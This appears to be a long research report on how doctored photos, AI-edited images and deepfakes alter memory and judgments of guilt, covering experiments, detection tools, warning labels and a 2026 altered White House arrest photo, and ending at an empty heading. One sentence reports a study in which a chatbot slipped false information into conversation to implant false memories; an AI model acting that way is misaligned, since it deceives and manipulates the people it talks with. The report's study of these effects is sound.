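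Altered news photographs can have an effect much faster. Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Loftus showed 299 people either original or doctored photographs of two protests, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007). According to Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*, the researchers added a crowd watching the lone man who stood in front of the tanks to the picture of the 1989 protest in Beijing's Tiananmen Square, and added riot police and a masked protester to the picture of a 2003 anti-war protest in Rome.

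People who saw the doctored photographs remembered the events as bigger and more violent than they had been. *Changing History* (2007) reports that viewers of the doctored Rome picture also recalled more physical confrontation, damage and injuries, and were less willing to join future protests. The picture showed none of those injuries, so viewers had inferred them from the police and the mask.

In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash used the same method with British events and found fewer effects. In the first of three experiments, 203 people saw a photograph of a runner carrying the Olympic torch before the 2012 London Games. For the doctored version, a graphic artist added protest placards and riot police and changed the runner's face from jubilant to worried. The other two experiments, with 174 and 217 people, used a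 photograph of the 2011 royal wedding with added protesters and police.

Doctored photographs affected the answers to 8 of the 28 questions across Nash's three experiments, whereas Sacchi and colleagues found an effect in 16 of 27 tests. When Nash pooled the data, the doctored pictures had a medium-sized effect on people's estimates of how many spectators were protesters, and a small-to-medium effect on their estimates of how many arrests police had made. The effect on perceived violence was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for testing many questions.

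So the edits mostly changed answers about what the picture showed, and had less effect on what people inferred from it. If expressions work the same way, an edited smile would distort the manager's memory of the worker's face more than his view of whether she took the money. But Nash's torch experiment can't show whether they do, because the placards and police could have produced the results on their own, and Nash didn't ask participants how the runner had felt.

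The pictures had about as much effect when people could see that they were fake or read a note saying so. Nash suggests that pictures of protesters and police make unrest easier to imagine, and that people then mistake this ease for memory. Nash also describes an earlier experiment with doctored video, in which trust in the footage explained most, but not all, of its effect on people's beliefs.

### Fake video and false accusations

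In Nash and Wade's *Innocent But Proven Guilty* (2008), people completed a gambling task on a computer. When they returned later that day, the researchers falsely accused them of cheating. The researchers told everyone that a video proved it, but showed only some of them the video, which they had doctored. Murphy and colleagues report that people who saw it were more likely to come to believe they had cheated.

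Everyone in this experiment faced the same accusation and heard that evidence existed. Any difference between the groups therefore came from watching the footage, not from the pressure of being accused. The distinction matters because interrogators can pressure a suspect by mentioning a recording without playing it.

Wade, Green and Nash (2010), in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, tested whether a fake video could make people accuse someone else. Sixty people did a gambling task with fake money, each sitting next to a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Later, some saw doctored footage of the partner cheating, some only heard that such footage existed, and a control group did neither. The researchers asked participants to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating. People who had seen the video were three times more likely to sign than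 people in either other group. The University of Warwick reports that almost half of those who saw the footage were prepared to believe it over what they had seen themselves.

This experiment is the closest in this section to the manager's situation, because the participants had been in the room and a false record led some of them to accuse an innocent person. If the researchers split the 60 people evenly, each group had only 20, so a few more or fewer signatures would have changed the ratio greatly. The participants were also busy with their own gambling and may not have watched their partner closely.

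These videos showed someone breaking the rules, a much larger change than an edited smile. They would count as deepfakes if AI had made them. An edited smile doesn't add an act for the manager to report, but it could change how he describes the worker's attitude.

### Pictures edited with AI

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first memory experiments to use generative AI, reported in *Synthetic Human Memories*. They showed 200 Americans aged 20 to 73 a set of 24 photographs for about five seconds each. The pictures included politicians, holiday views, a wedding and an astronaut. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before looking at a second set of pictures.

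Each of four groups of 50 people saw a different second set. One group saw the same photographs again, and another saw versions edited with the AI tools in Adobe Photoshop. A third saw five-second AI videos made from the original photographs, and the last saw AI videos made from the edited ones. The researchers edited only 12 of the 24 photographs. They left the other 12 unedited to check that the groups were otherwise similar, and found no differences between the groups on these.

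Pataranutaporn and colleagues made three kinds of edit:

- people: they changed one woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity and the gender of someone in a group
- objects: they added a military vehicle and a stop sign, and removed military uniforms
- surroundings: they removed signs of melting ice, and changed a background and the time of day

One of the edits changed an expression. Participants then answered one question about each original photograph, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling. The photograph appeared beside the question, with the detail it asked about hidden. Participants could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 (extremely lacking in confidence) to 7 (extremely confident). The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The table gives the results for the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

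| What the group saw second | Wrong answers | Right answers | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.54 |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.38 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.03 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.41 |

People who saw edited photographs gave 1.67 times as many wrong answers as the control group, and those who saw videos of edited photographs gave 2.05 times as many. The effect sizes, calculated from the published averages and spreads, are large (d = 0.83 and 1.19). But even the video group gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones. It is less clear that video misleads people more than a still picture does, because the paper reports that the two groups that saw edits differed reliably in right answers but not in wrong ones.

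The results for confidence are weaker. Edited photographs raised confidence in wrong answers by half a point over the control group, which was not a reliable difference. Videos of edited photographs raised it by 0.88 points (d = 0.49), a reliable difference. The researchers describe the video group's confidence as 1.19 times the control group's, but a ratio means little on a scale that starts at 1.

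A witness's confidence can persuade a court. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the case of Steve Titus, whom a rape victim picked out of a set of photographs with low confidence. She had become much surer by the trial, after suggestive identification procedures and further information from the police, and the court convicted him. He was later exonerated.

Edits to people produced the most wrong answers, with rates of 19% in the control group, 42% for edited photographs and 45% for videos of those photographs. The corresponding rates were 10%, 25% and 33% for surroundings, and 16%, 21% and 37% for objects. The paper lists only three edits of each kind, so one unusual photograph could account for much of any difference between the kinds. It also gives no separate result for the woman's expression. The experiment shows that people misremember pictures after seeing edited versions, but not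 how much an edited expression contributes.

Younger people were slightly more susceptible. The statistical model implies that someone aged 30 would give about one more wrong answer than someone aged 60. Education, familiarity with AI filters and distrust of the media made no reliable difference.

Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it is. The control group saw the correct photographs twice, which would have refreshed their memory, while people shown edits saw the correct version only once. A fairer comparison would include a group that saw the originals once and nothing afterwards. Participants also had only about five seconds for each photograph and no reason to care about details such as a stop sign, whereas a witness who spends 40 seconds face to face with someone has much more to remember.

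Other features of the experiment could make the effect look smaller than it would be outside the laboratory. Participants saw the edited versions once and took the test immediately, while they still remembered the originals well. The manager might watch the clip several times over months as his own memory fades. AI tools have also improved since the researchers made these edits. They used Luma's Dream Machine, which invented movement for a still picture, whereas the 2026 tools described earlier can change the expression in an existing video and leave the rest unchanged.

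### Can a sentence mislead as well as a picture?

No group in that experiment read a false description of the photographs, so it can't show whether the pictures misled people more than words would have. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* that the 2002 balloon experiment and the study of protest photographs had no such group either.

In 2005, Maryanne Garry and Wade compared a doctored photograph of a balloon ride with a written description of about 45 words. The description produced more false memory reports. Wade and colleagues explain that a description leaves people free to imagine the balloon, the weather and their companions in ways that feel familiar, while a photograph fixes these details, and some of them may feel wrong.

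Wade and colleagues gave 53 people both kinds of evidence and varied the order. Those who read the description first reported more false images and memories by the end of the week than those who saw the photograph first. But after the first interview, when each person had seen only one kind, those who had read the description did not report more than those who had seen the photograph. Wade and colleagues suggest that the 2005 descriptions may have worked better because they named the person's home town.

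In *Face/Off*, Murphy and colleagues compared text with deepfakes. They showed 436 people information about six film remakes, two of which did not exist. Three came with a video clip and the others only with a short description. The clips of the invented remakes were deepfakes, such as one of Will Smith in *The Matrix*. The table shows how many people said they remembered each invented film.

| Invented remake | With a deepfake clip | With text only |
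|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* (Charlize Theron) | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* (Chris Pratt) | 42% | 44% |
| *The Shining* (Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie) | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix* (Will Smith) | 39% | 45% |

None of the differences was reliable. Participants rated the deepfakes between 50 and 72 out of 100 for how convincing they were, so more realistic clips might mislead more people today. But a one- or two-sentence description alone misled many people.

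Ching and colleagues searched research published up to April 2024 and found only two studies of deepfakes and memory, *Face/Off* and an earlier study of invented news stories. The earlier study also found that deepfakes were no more effective than text. Chatbots may be able to implant false memories through text too. In one study listed by MIT Media Lab's *AI-Implanted False Memories*, false information slipped into a chatbot's conversation led people to form more false memories.

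Words can also change the meaning of a picture. Nash describes an experiment in which people saw a doctored photograph of President George W. Bush with a baseball star. The picture was harmless, but its caption made the story damaging by saying that the two had been on holiday together in the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina. Nearly half of the participants said they remembered the invented political events they had seen, especially events that suited their politics.

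A colleague's email saying that the worker "smirked the whole time" could therefore distort the manager's memory as much as an edited clip would. But the manager knows who wrote the email and can check it against the recording. If the recording itself has been edited, it will seem to confirm the smile. These experiments don't suggest that a subtle edit distorts memory more than a lie does, but the edit's effect would be much harder to correct.

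### Changed memories or changed answers?

People can give a wrong answer on a memory test without their memory having changed. Suppose 40% of people never took in a detail of the original photograph. If they saw only the original and half of them guessed wrong, 20% of all answers would be wrong. If they also saw an edited version and most relied on it, wrong answers could rise to 35%. The edit would have affected many answers without altering anyone's memory of the original. Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a false memory, so their results are compatible with this explanation.

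A different question could separate the two possibilities. Suppose a bride looked serious in the original and was smiling in the edited version. The researchers could ask whether she had looked serious or had been crying, without offering smiling as an answer. Anyone who still remembered the serious face would choose it. If people who saw the edited version chose it less often than people who saw only the original, the edit must have damaged their memory or made it harder to recall. Memory researchers have used this kind of test since the 1980s, but none of the experiments described here did.

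*Face/Off* used an even looser measure, counting people as remembering a film if they said they had seen it, seen clips of it or merely heard of it. Having heard of a remake is a belief about the film, not a memory of watching it. After learning that some of the films might be invented, people rated the fake ones at only 30 out of 100 for being real, compared with 66 for the real ones, so apparently many had not been very sure about the fake films.

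People can also come to believe that something happened without remembering it. In the balloon experiment with 53 people, Wade and colleagues had judges separately rate how strongly each person believed the ride had happened. Among people with no images or memories of it, those who had read the description first still scored 3.4 out of 5 for belief, and those who had seen the photograph first scored 2.5.

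The signatures in the experiment on false testimony are harder to interpret. Some people may have remembered seeing the partner cheat. Others may have signed because the video convinced them that the partner had cheated, even though the statement said they had seen it themselves.

Critics have recently raised the same problem with research on false memories of whole events. In a 1990s experiment, 25% of participants seemed to accept a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, and a larger replication in 2023 found 35%. According to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, a new analysis of the 2023 data found that none of the participants had formed a fully false memory. Many had described real events or expressed serious doubts about the invented details. Andrews and Brewin (2025), in *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories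 as Researchers Thought*, warn that lawyers use the claim that memories are easy to implant to cast doubt on people who bring cases to court.

This criticism also applies to the balloon experiments, since only 4 of the 20 students had a clear memory of the ride. The criticism is weaker for details of a real event, as in the case of the manager, who did question the worker and only has to be wrong about her mouth.

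A false belief can harm the worker as much as a false memory, because the tribunal hears the same testimony. The difference matters when someone tries to correct the mistake. If the manager still remembers her real face but trusts the clip more, the original recording or a careful question about where he saw the smile might bring the memory back. If the edited face has replaced the real one in his memory, the original recording could still convince him that he is wrong, but he wouldn't remember seeing her real expression.

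### Remembering an expression

People may misremember an expression even if nobody has edited it. In 2001 the psychologists Jamin Halberstadt and Paula Niedenthal showed people faces that blended anger with happiness. They asked participants to explain why each person felt one of these emotions, which the researchers had chosen. Later, participants watched an animation of each face changing gradually from angry to happy and tried to find the expression they had seen. They remembered a face as angrier if they had explained its anger than if they had explained its happiness. In further experiments, the bias was strongest when people had to explain the emotion, and it also occurred with blends of anger and sadness.

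Disciplinary forms often ask for this kind of explanation. If the manager writes that the worker looked smug because she thought she had got away with it, he may later remember a smugger face than the one he saw. An edited clip could increase this bias by giving him a reason to write "smug". The clip would then affect his memory through both the altered picture and his own explanation. No experiment described here tested these two effects together.

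The animation that Halberstadt and Niedenthal used would also suit a test of edited expressions, because a smile, unlike the presence of a stop sign in a photograph, can vary in strength. Researchers could have people talk to someone with a neutral face, then a week later show them a recording with an added smile and ask them to adjust the smile on a slider to match the face they had met. Settings close to neutral would show that the original memory had survived, settings close to the edited smile would suggest that people had replaced it or confused the two, and settings in between would suggest a blend. The researchers would need to check individual settings as well as the average, because a group in which half remembered no smile and half remembered the edited one would also average to the middle.

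## Experiments on spotting edits and warning viewers

Viewers would be better protected if they noticed that a clip had been edited, or if someone told them before they watched it, but researchers have tested these protections separately. In detection experiments, people and software try to tell real pictures from fake ones, but no one judges what the person shown meant to do. In warning experiments, participants do judge guilt, but from deepfakes in which someone says things they never said. No one appears to have warned viewers about an altered smile and then asked them to judge the person shown.

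### How often people notice small edits

A viewer who calls every clip fake catches every edit but also rejects every real recording. If half the clips in a test are fake, that viewer is right 50% of the time, the same as someone who guesses. A useful test therefore reports both how many edited clips people catch and how many real ones they call fake.

In *FakeParts*, Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and programs detect fake videos. They collected 25,000 fake videos, some wholly AI-generated and others real clips with one aspect changed. Eighty people each labelled 20 clips as real or fake, and the researchers also ran seven detection programs. The table gives the average probability that people and programs called each type of clip fake.

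| Type of clip | People | Seven detectors, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 24% | 0–19% |
| Wholly AI-generated | 77% | 0–56% |
| Object removed | 59% | 0–34% |
| Face swapped | 61% | 0–100% |
| Frames interpolated | 68% | 0–40% |
| Scene extended beyond the frame | 80% | 0–13% |
| Colours changed | 98% | 0–31% |

Brison and colleagues found that people caught, on average, 77% of wholly generated clips and 70% of partly edited ones, a smaller gap than their claim that partial edits cut human accuracy by over 30%. The 70% figure includes recoloured animals, which almost everyone spotted, and falls to 65% without them. Their collection contains no clips in which only an expression changed. Its interpolated clips are cruder than smoothed security footage, because software generated 21 frames between the first and last frames of each clip.

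People wrongly called about a quarter of the real clips fake. If one in 20 clips shown to employment tribunals were edited, and viewers caught 60% of the edited clips but also suspected 24% of the real ones, only about 12% of the clips they suspected would be edited.

The edits in *Multiverse Through Deepfakes* (Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) are closer in purpose to the shop worker's false smile. The researchers asked AI models to suggest minimal changes that would make the main person in a photograph appear remorseful, proud, nonchalant or naive, then had other models make them. About a third of the edits changed only the person, for example their expression, gaze, pose or clothing. The rest involved objects or the background.

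Eighteen people sorted 50 of the pictures, half of them real, into real and fake with 61.67% accuracy. For the pictures they thought were fake, they also had to say whether the person, an object or the scene had changed, and their answers overlapped with the correct ones by only about 25%. Gupta and colleagues asked an AI model, not people, to describe how each edit changed the impression the picture gave. Their experiment therefore shows that small edits aimed at a person's apparent attitude are hard to spot, but it didn't test whether viewers would take the person to be proud or sorry.

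Detection also depends on the editing tool. For *CannyEdit* (2025), 137 people saw pairs of pictures and chose the one that AI had edited. When the tool's output appeared beside a real picture, ordinary users chose correctly 49.2% of the time and experts 42%, while guessing would give 50%. They picked out the output of competing tools 76% to 89% of the time. These were relatively capable viewers, because the researchers had excluded people who did badly in a screening test. The edits were not specific to faces.

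Sound can help viewers spot a fake, but much less if the voice is real. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), 501 people judged whether speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden were real. They were right 57% of the time from a transcript, 64% from silent video and 86% from video with sound. Editing only a speaker's smile leaves the real voice in place, so the silent-video result is the better guide to such edits. The same team later made better deepfakes with 2023 software. People caught 83% of those voiced by an actor but 72% of those with a synthetic voice.

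Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five image generators released between 2020 and 2025. Accuracy depended heavily on the generator, and the newest ones did not always fool more people. Teaching people each generator's typical flaws improved most scores, and the 342 people who returned five months later had not become significantly worse. However, AI had made these faces from scratch, so viewers could look for flaws such as over-smooth skin or hair that merged into the face. Most such flaws would not appear in a real recording edited only to raise a lip corner slightly.

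Participants in all these experiments knew that some of the pictures might be fake and were looking for the fakes. People on the video dates described earlier did not know this, and apparently noticed nothing. The manager is more like the people on the dates, because he or she has no reason to doubt the shop's own camera.

### How well software finds altered expressions

Most detection software was trained on face swaps and re-enacted faces. Mazaheri and Roy-Chowdhury (2021), in *Detection and Localization of Facial Expression Manipulations*, wrote that no earlier work had specifically addressed altered expressions. They combined a manipulation detector with emotion-recognition software, which directed the detector to areas such as the mouth and eyebrows. On one set of re-enacted faces, the combined system's accuracy was more than 3% higher than that of the best existing methods.

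In *Detecting Localized Deepfake Manipulations Using Action Unit-Guided Video Representations*, Anand, Sankar and Nair (2025) tested nine existing detectors on more recent edits. They used seven editing methods to make videos with local changes, such as an added smile, a look of anger or disgust, or different eyebrows. They report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake video a higher "fake" score than a random real one, where 50% is chance.

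The best existing detector scored between 65% and 76%, depending on the editing method, down from 93% on a standard set of face swaps. The worst scored 27% to 35%, so it usually rated the real videos as more suspicious than the edited ones. Anand and colleagues built a detector that also learns individual facial movements, such as raising a brow or pulling a lip corner, and it scored 87% to 93%. It recognised these editing methods even though they had trained it only on older face swaps and re-enactments.

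An employer cannot work out from an AUC how many real recordings the software would flag, because that depends on the threshold chosen. Anand and colleagues' detector could also miss brief expressions, because it examines only 16 evenly spaced frames per video. In a 40-second clip, that is one frame every 2.5 seconds, so a false smile lasting half a second would usually fall between two frames.

An examiner could divide the clip into 40 one-second pieces and test each one. But if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of real pieces, and its errors were independent, a genuine clip would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

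Retraining greatly improves detection software on edits made with tools covered in its training. One detector that Gupta and colleagues tested initially classified every picture as real. After training on their edited pictures, it caught 98% of the fakes and correctly passed 94% of the real ones. At that rate, it would still wrongly flag about 60 of every 1,000 real pictures, and its accuracy may drop when a new editing tool appears.

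*Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) reports that models detected face swaps more reliably when the person was showing emotion, because swapping disrupts the coordinated movement of several facial muscles. The clips that fooled people were different from those that fooled the models, so using both might catch more fakes. It is unclear whether an edit that changes only the expression would disrupt movement in the same way. Newer editing tools copy movement from a video of a real face, so its timing may look natural.

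### A confession that viewers knew was fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether warning viewers about a deepfake is enough to stop it from influencing them. They ran three preregistered experiments (with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance) on 175, 275 and 223 people.

The first two experiments used a one-minute video, made to look secretly filmed in a bar, in which a fictional local official called John Carter admits taking a bribe. An actor played Carter, and the researchers made the deepfake by replacing his face with another actor's. In a control version of the original video, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

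In the first experiment, 75 people saw the deepfake after reading that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". They rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, compared with −0.40 among the 100 people who saw the control video (d = 0.96). They also thought him much less suitable for public office (d = 1.02). In the warned group, 53% gave what the video showed as their reason for judging him guilty, compared with 12% of the control group.

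Some of these people might not have believed the warning, but the 52 of the 75 who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake also gave an average guilt rating of 0.87. More than half of those 52 still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

The second experiment added a real confession, a group that saw the deepfake without any warning, and a generic warning that read "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The table shows the average guilt rating and, in brackets, how many people judged Carter guilty because of the video.

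| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 (32 of 37) | 0.73 (25 of 40) | 0.62 (16 of 34) |
| Real confession | 2.18 (35 of 39) | 1.49 (32 of 39) | 1.29 (25 of 38) |
| Control, words masked | −0.29 (5 of 48) | not tested | not tested |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised guilt ratings by 2.43 points over the control video. With the specific warning, it still raised them by 0.91 points (d = 0.60), a little over a third as much. The 47 people who had received either warning and believed the video was fake gave an average guilt rating of 0.43, still above the control group's (d = 0.44). Because this group was so small, the true effect could be close to zero or quite large.

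The two warnings had almost the same effect on how guilty people thought Carter was, but only the specific one made people surer that the video was fake. On the same scale, people rated the deepfake's fakeness at 1.88 after the specific warning, 0.18 after the generic one and 0.27 after none. People who had no warning rated the real video's fakeness at 0.33, so they apparently couldn't tell the deepfake from the real video.

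The third experiment, run in 2024, used a different story and newer technology. An invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. Generative AI created the deepfake confession from a three-minute video of the actress. People who saw the real confession without a warning rated her guilt at 2.00, while those who saw the deepfake with a specific warning rated it at 1.04 (d = 0.53). The 30 people who believed the warning rated it at 0.67, and half of them still relied on the video. The experiment had no control video without a confession, so it can't show how much of the remaining belief came from the deepfake.

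Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a problem they call "nested fiction". Participants judged an invented person in an invented story that contained a fake video. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, as a cinema audience accepts that a character is a murderer while knowing the film is fiction. The participants' written explanations gave no sign of this, but the researchers say they can't rule it out. The results for people who believed the warning need the most caution, because "the video is fake" and "Carter took the money" can both be true in a story.

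A faked confession is also a much larger change than a subtle edit. It states guilt directly, while a false smile only suggests an attitude, so the smile might influence viewers less after a warning. But a viewer who knows that a confession is fake knows what to ignore, whereas a manager who learns only that the clip "has been altered" might discount the worker's real answers and keep his impression of her smirk.

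A viewer would also find little in the picture to support the warning. In all three experiments, people who believed the video was fake gave something in the video, such as visual defects, as their reason more often than they mentioned the warning. In the third, 24 of the 30 people who believed it was fake cited the video and six cited the warning.

### Why false information lasts

Psychologists knew long before deepfakes that information can keep influencing people's judgment after they have been told it is false. They call this the continued influence effect. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research on jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence as one example.

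One explanation is that people build a mental account of what happened, and a correction leaves a gap in it. After the manager learns that software added the smile, the cash is still missing and he has no other suspect. He may keep treating the smile as evidence because it completes the story. This would suggest that a correction works better when it also gives another explanation of what happened.

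Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) continued Clark and Lewandowsky's work in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which reports two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had witnessed the crash and named a local politician as the driver. The politician did not appear in the video, so his face could not affect participants' judgments.

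Before watching the clip, some people read that it had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The warning lowered their belief in the politician's guilt by about 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment (calculated from the published test). But they still believed in his guilt more than people who had read about the crash and seen no video.

Spearing and colleagues also tested whether the warning would work better when the witness was less credible. In the first experiment, they gave the woman a British or an Indian accent, expecting British participants to trust the Indian accent less. Participants instead trusted the Indian accent more, perhaps because they more easily heard something artificial in the accent they knew best.

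In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The attack on her character lowered guilt ratings, but the warning then had less effect. It reduced ratings by roughly 0.7 standard deviations for the doctor and 0.3 for the fraudster, again calculated from the published tests. The difference may be because people already believed the fraudster less. Together, the warning and the attack removed only about half of the video's effect.

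Warnings are probably less effective on real websites than in these experiments. The experiments showed the warning on the screen by itself for at least five seconds, while a label on a real website is easy to miss.

Corrections shown after the video have a similar limit. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In 2021, some participants saw a deepfake of the American politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. They found the videos much less believable than real ones, but their opinion of the politicians still fell, most of all among the politicians' supporters.

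A fact-check right after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. Media literacy advice before the video had almost no effect. Most of the damage faded within the week, although the American participants who saw the video twice thought even worse of Pelosi.

The gap between belief and reputation matters for subtle edits, because a smile mostly affects what viewers think of a person. The manager might accept that the smirk was false and still dislike the worker. The fading is more reassuring, but it would come too late if the manager decided to dismiss the worker the same afternoon. The Dutch and American videos also showed politicians expressing views very unlike their own, and the researchers suggest testing subtler edits that people might not suspect at all.

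### The wording of a label

Several governments now require labels on AI-made media, and a label's wording affects how much viewers discount what they see. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 7,579 Americans (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). Each person saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. They said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, then rated how much they believed its claim.

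Every label reduced belief slightly. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. The second compared process labels, such as "edited or digitally altered", with a statement that the image "could mislead people". The largest reduction, 0.34, came from a label that combined "generated using artificial intelligence" with that statement. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or comment on the post.

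In the threshold model from the first section, if half of viewers would accept a claim, a reduction of 0.25 standard deviations still leaves 40% accepting it. These images were also entirely AI-generated and misleading, so viewers were right to believe them less after seeing the labels. The label "Edited or digitally altered" would apply equally to an added smirk, a brightened picture and a blurred bystander, and the experiments don't show whether viewers would treat these edits differently.

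Labels might also work better for some expressions than others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Eiserbeck and colleagues showed people real photographs and described some as AI-generated. Believing that a smile was fake largely removed the brain's early emotional response to it, but believing that an angry face was fake made no difference. A warning might therefore weaken the effect of an added smile but not of an added scowl. However, the experiment measured brain responses, and someone can react to an angry face without blaming the person.

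Mitrevska and colleagues ran their own experiment with 30 people, using real and AI-generated faces with correct labels, wrong labels or none. Labelled faces drew more and shorter glances. Wrong labels produced a stronger brain response associated with reconsidering what one sees, but labels did not change the later response associated with emotional involvement. Other people had consistently recognised the AI faces as artificial, so participants may have noticed that some labels were wrong. The manager would have no such clue if someone wrongly labelled the worker's real expression as fake.

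### When warnings make people doubt real footage

Warnings also weakened belief in Carter's real confession. After the generic warning, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49 (d = 0.60), even though people were no more likely to say the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against generic warnings for this reason.

Whether such a warning does more good than harm depends on how common fakes are. In the second experiment, the warning reduced the share of people who judged Carter guilty because of the video by 24 percentage points for the deepfake and 8 for the real confession. If both errors matter equally, the warning prevents more mistakes than it causes only when about a quarter or more of the videos are fake. This threshold is very rough because each group had about 40 people. Few courts or employers are likely to see fakes that often, so a judge who warned every jury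 about deepfakes might mainly make jurors doubt genuine evidence.

A specific but false warning did more damage. People who read that the real confession was a deepfake rated Carter's guilt at 1.29, and many came to think the video was fake. In the third experiment, the same false warning lowered Palmer's guilt rating from 2.00 to 1.56, a smaller effect that was not statistically reliable, and people barely changed their minds about whether the video was real. It is not clear why the warning had less effect on people who watched the influencer's video.

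A guilty person can exploit this doubt by calling a true recording fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Subtle edits make this lie easier to tell. A manager who really did sneer at the worker on camera can admit that he was there and said every word, but claim that software changed his face. A viewer who knows that such edits exist cannot refute him by looking at the clip.

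Poor picture quality can also create doubt. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with an educational video about viruses. People found the video less credible when a deepfake face replaced the presenter's, and also when the researchers laid a faint duplicate image over the real footage. As with the video-call faults described earlier, this loss of credibility might affect a poor genuine recording but would not affect a clean edit. The experiments measured trust in a lecture, so the effect on evidence of wrongdoing could be different.

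Spearing and colleagues cite evidence that when only some misleading items are labeled, people assume that unlabeled items are accurate, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Other studies found that warnings reduced trust in both true and false material. In Spearing and colleagues' own experiments, people who had read the warning also trusted the voiceover about the witness less. If the implied truth effect applies to recordings, a platform that labels obvious deepfakes but misses small changes to facial expressions could make an edited clip more convincing than it would be without any labels.

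## Documented cases of edited records

Real cases can establish that someone altered a record and where it appeared, but they can rarely show what viewers would have concluded from the original, because there is no comparison group as there would be in an experiment. The cases differ in who knew about the edit. White House staff posted an altered face and defended it. Some phone owners choose a setting that lets software pick between faces. Police in Maine insisted that an altered photograph was genuine until they went back to the original.

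### A weeping face on the White House account

On 18 January 2026, protesters interrupted a service at Cities Church in St. Paul, Minnesota, because one of its pastors was a senior official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP, helped lead the protest. Federal agents arrested her four days later.

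That morning, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that the White House account posted the same scene about 30 minutes later, but with Levy Armstrong looking distressed and tears running down her face. The caption called her a "far-left agitator", and Vice President JD Vance reposted the picture. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that image searches found no earlier copy of the weeping version.

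The tears were a bigger change than the shop worker's raised smile, but the person, place and moment were real, so the case closely resembles a subtle edit. The picture had no watermark or label. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* notes that people could see the change only by comparing the picture with the version posted earlier.

The White House did not dispute the alteration. Its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, wrote on X, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A spokesperson told NOTUS by email that the account often posts memes and that pictures of detained immigrants President Trump had shown reporters that week were not altered. Viewers cannot confirm that those pictures are unaltered by looking at them, and they have reason to doubt it after the altered photograph.

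David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell University, said that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke. He said its purpose was less clear than that of the cartoonish images the administration had posted before (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*). Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, told Huamani that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise a meme instantly, but their grandparents might not, because it looks real.

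Levy Armstrong's husband had filmed the arrest, and she released the video the next day. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that the video runs for more than seven minutes and that she never appears to cry in it. She asks an agent why he is recording her. "It's not going to be on Twitter," he replies, and later, "We don't want to create a false narrative." The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* also describes her as collected in the footage. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was there, said that she was calm. An earlier copy of the photograph, a video from another camera and a witness therefore all contradicted the altered photograph of her weeping. The shop worker would have only the manager's memory and whatever copy of the clip the shop had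 kept.

### Three answers from one detector

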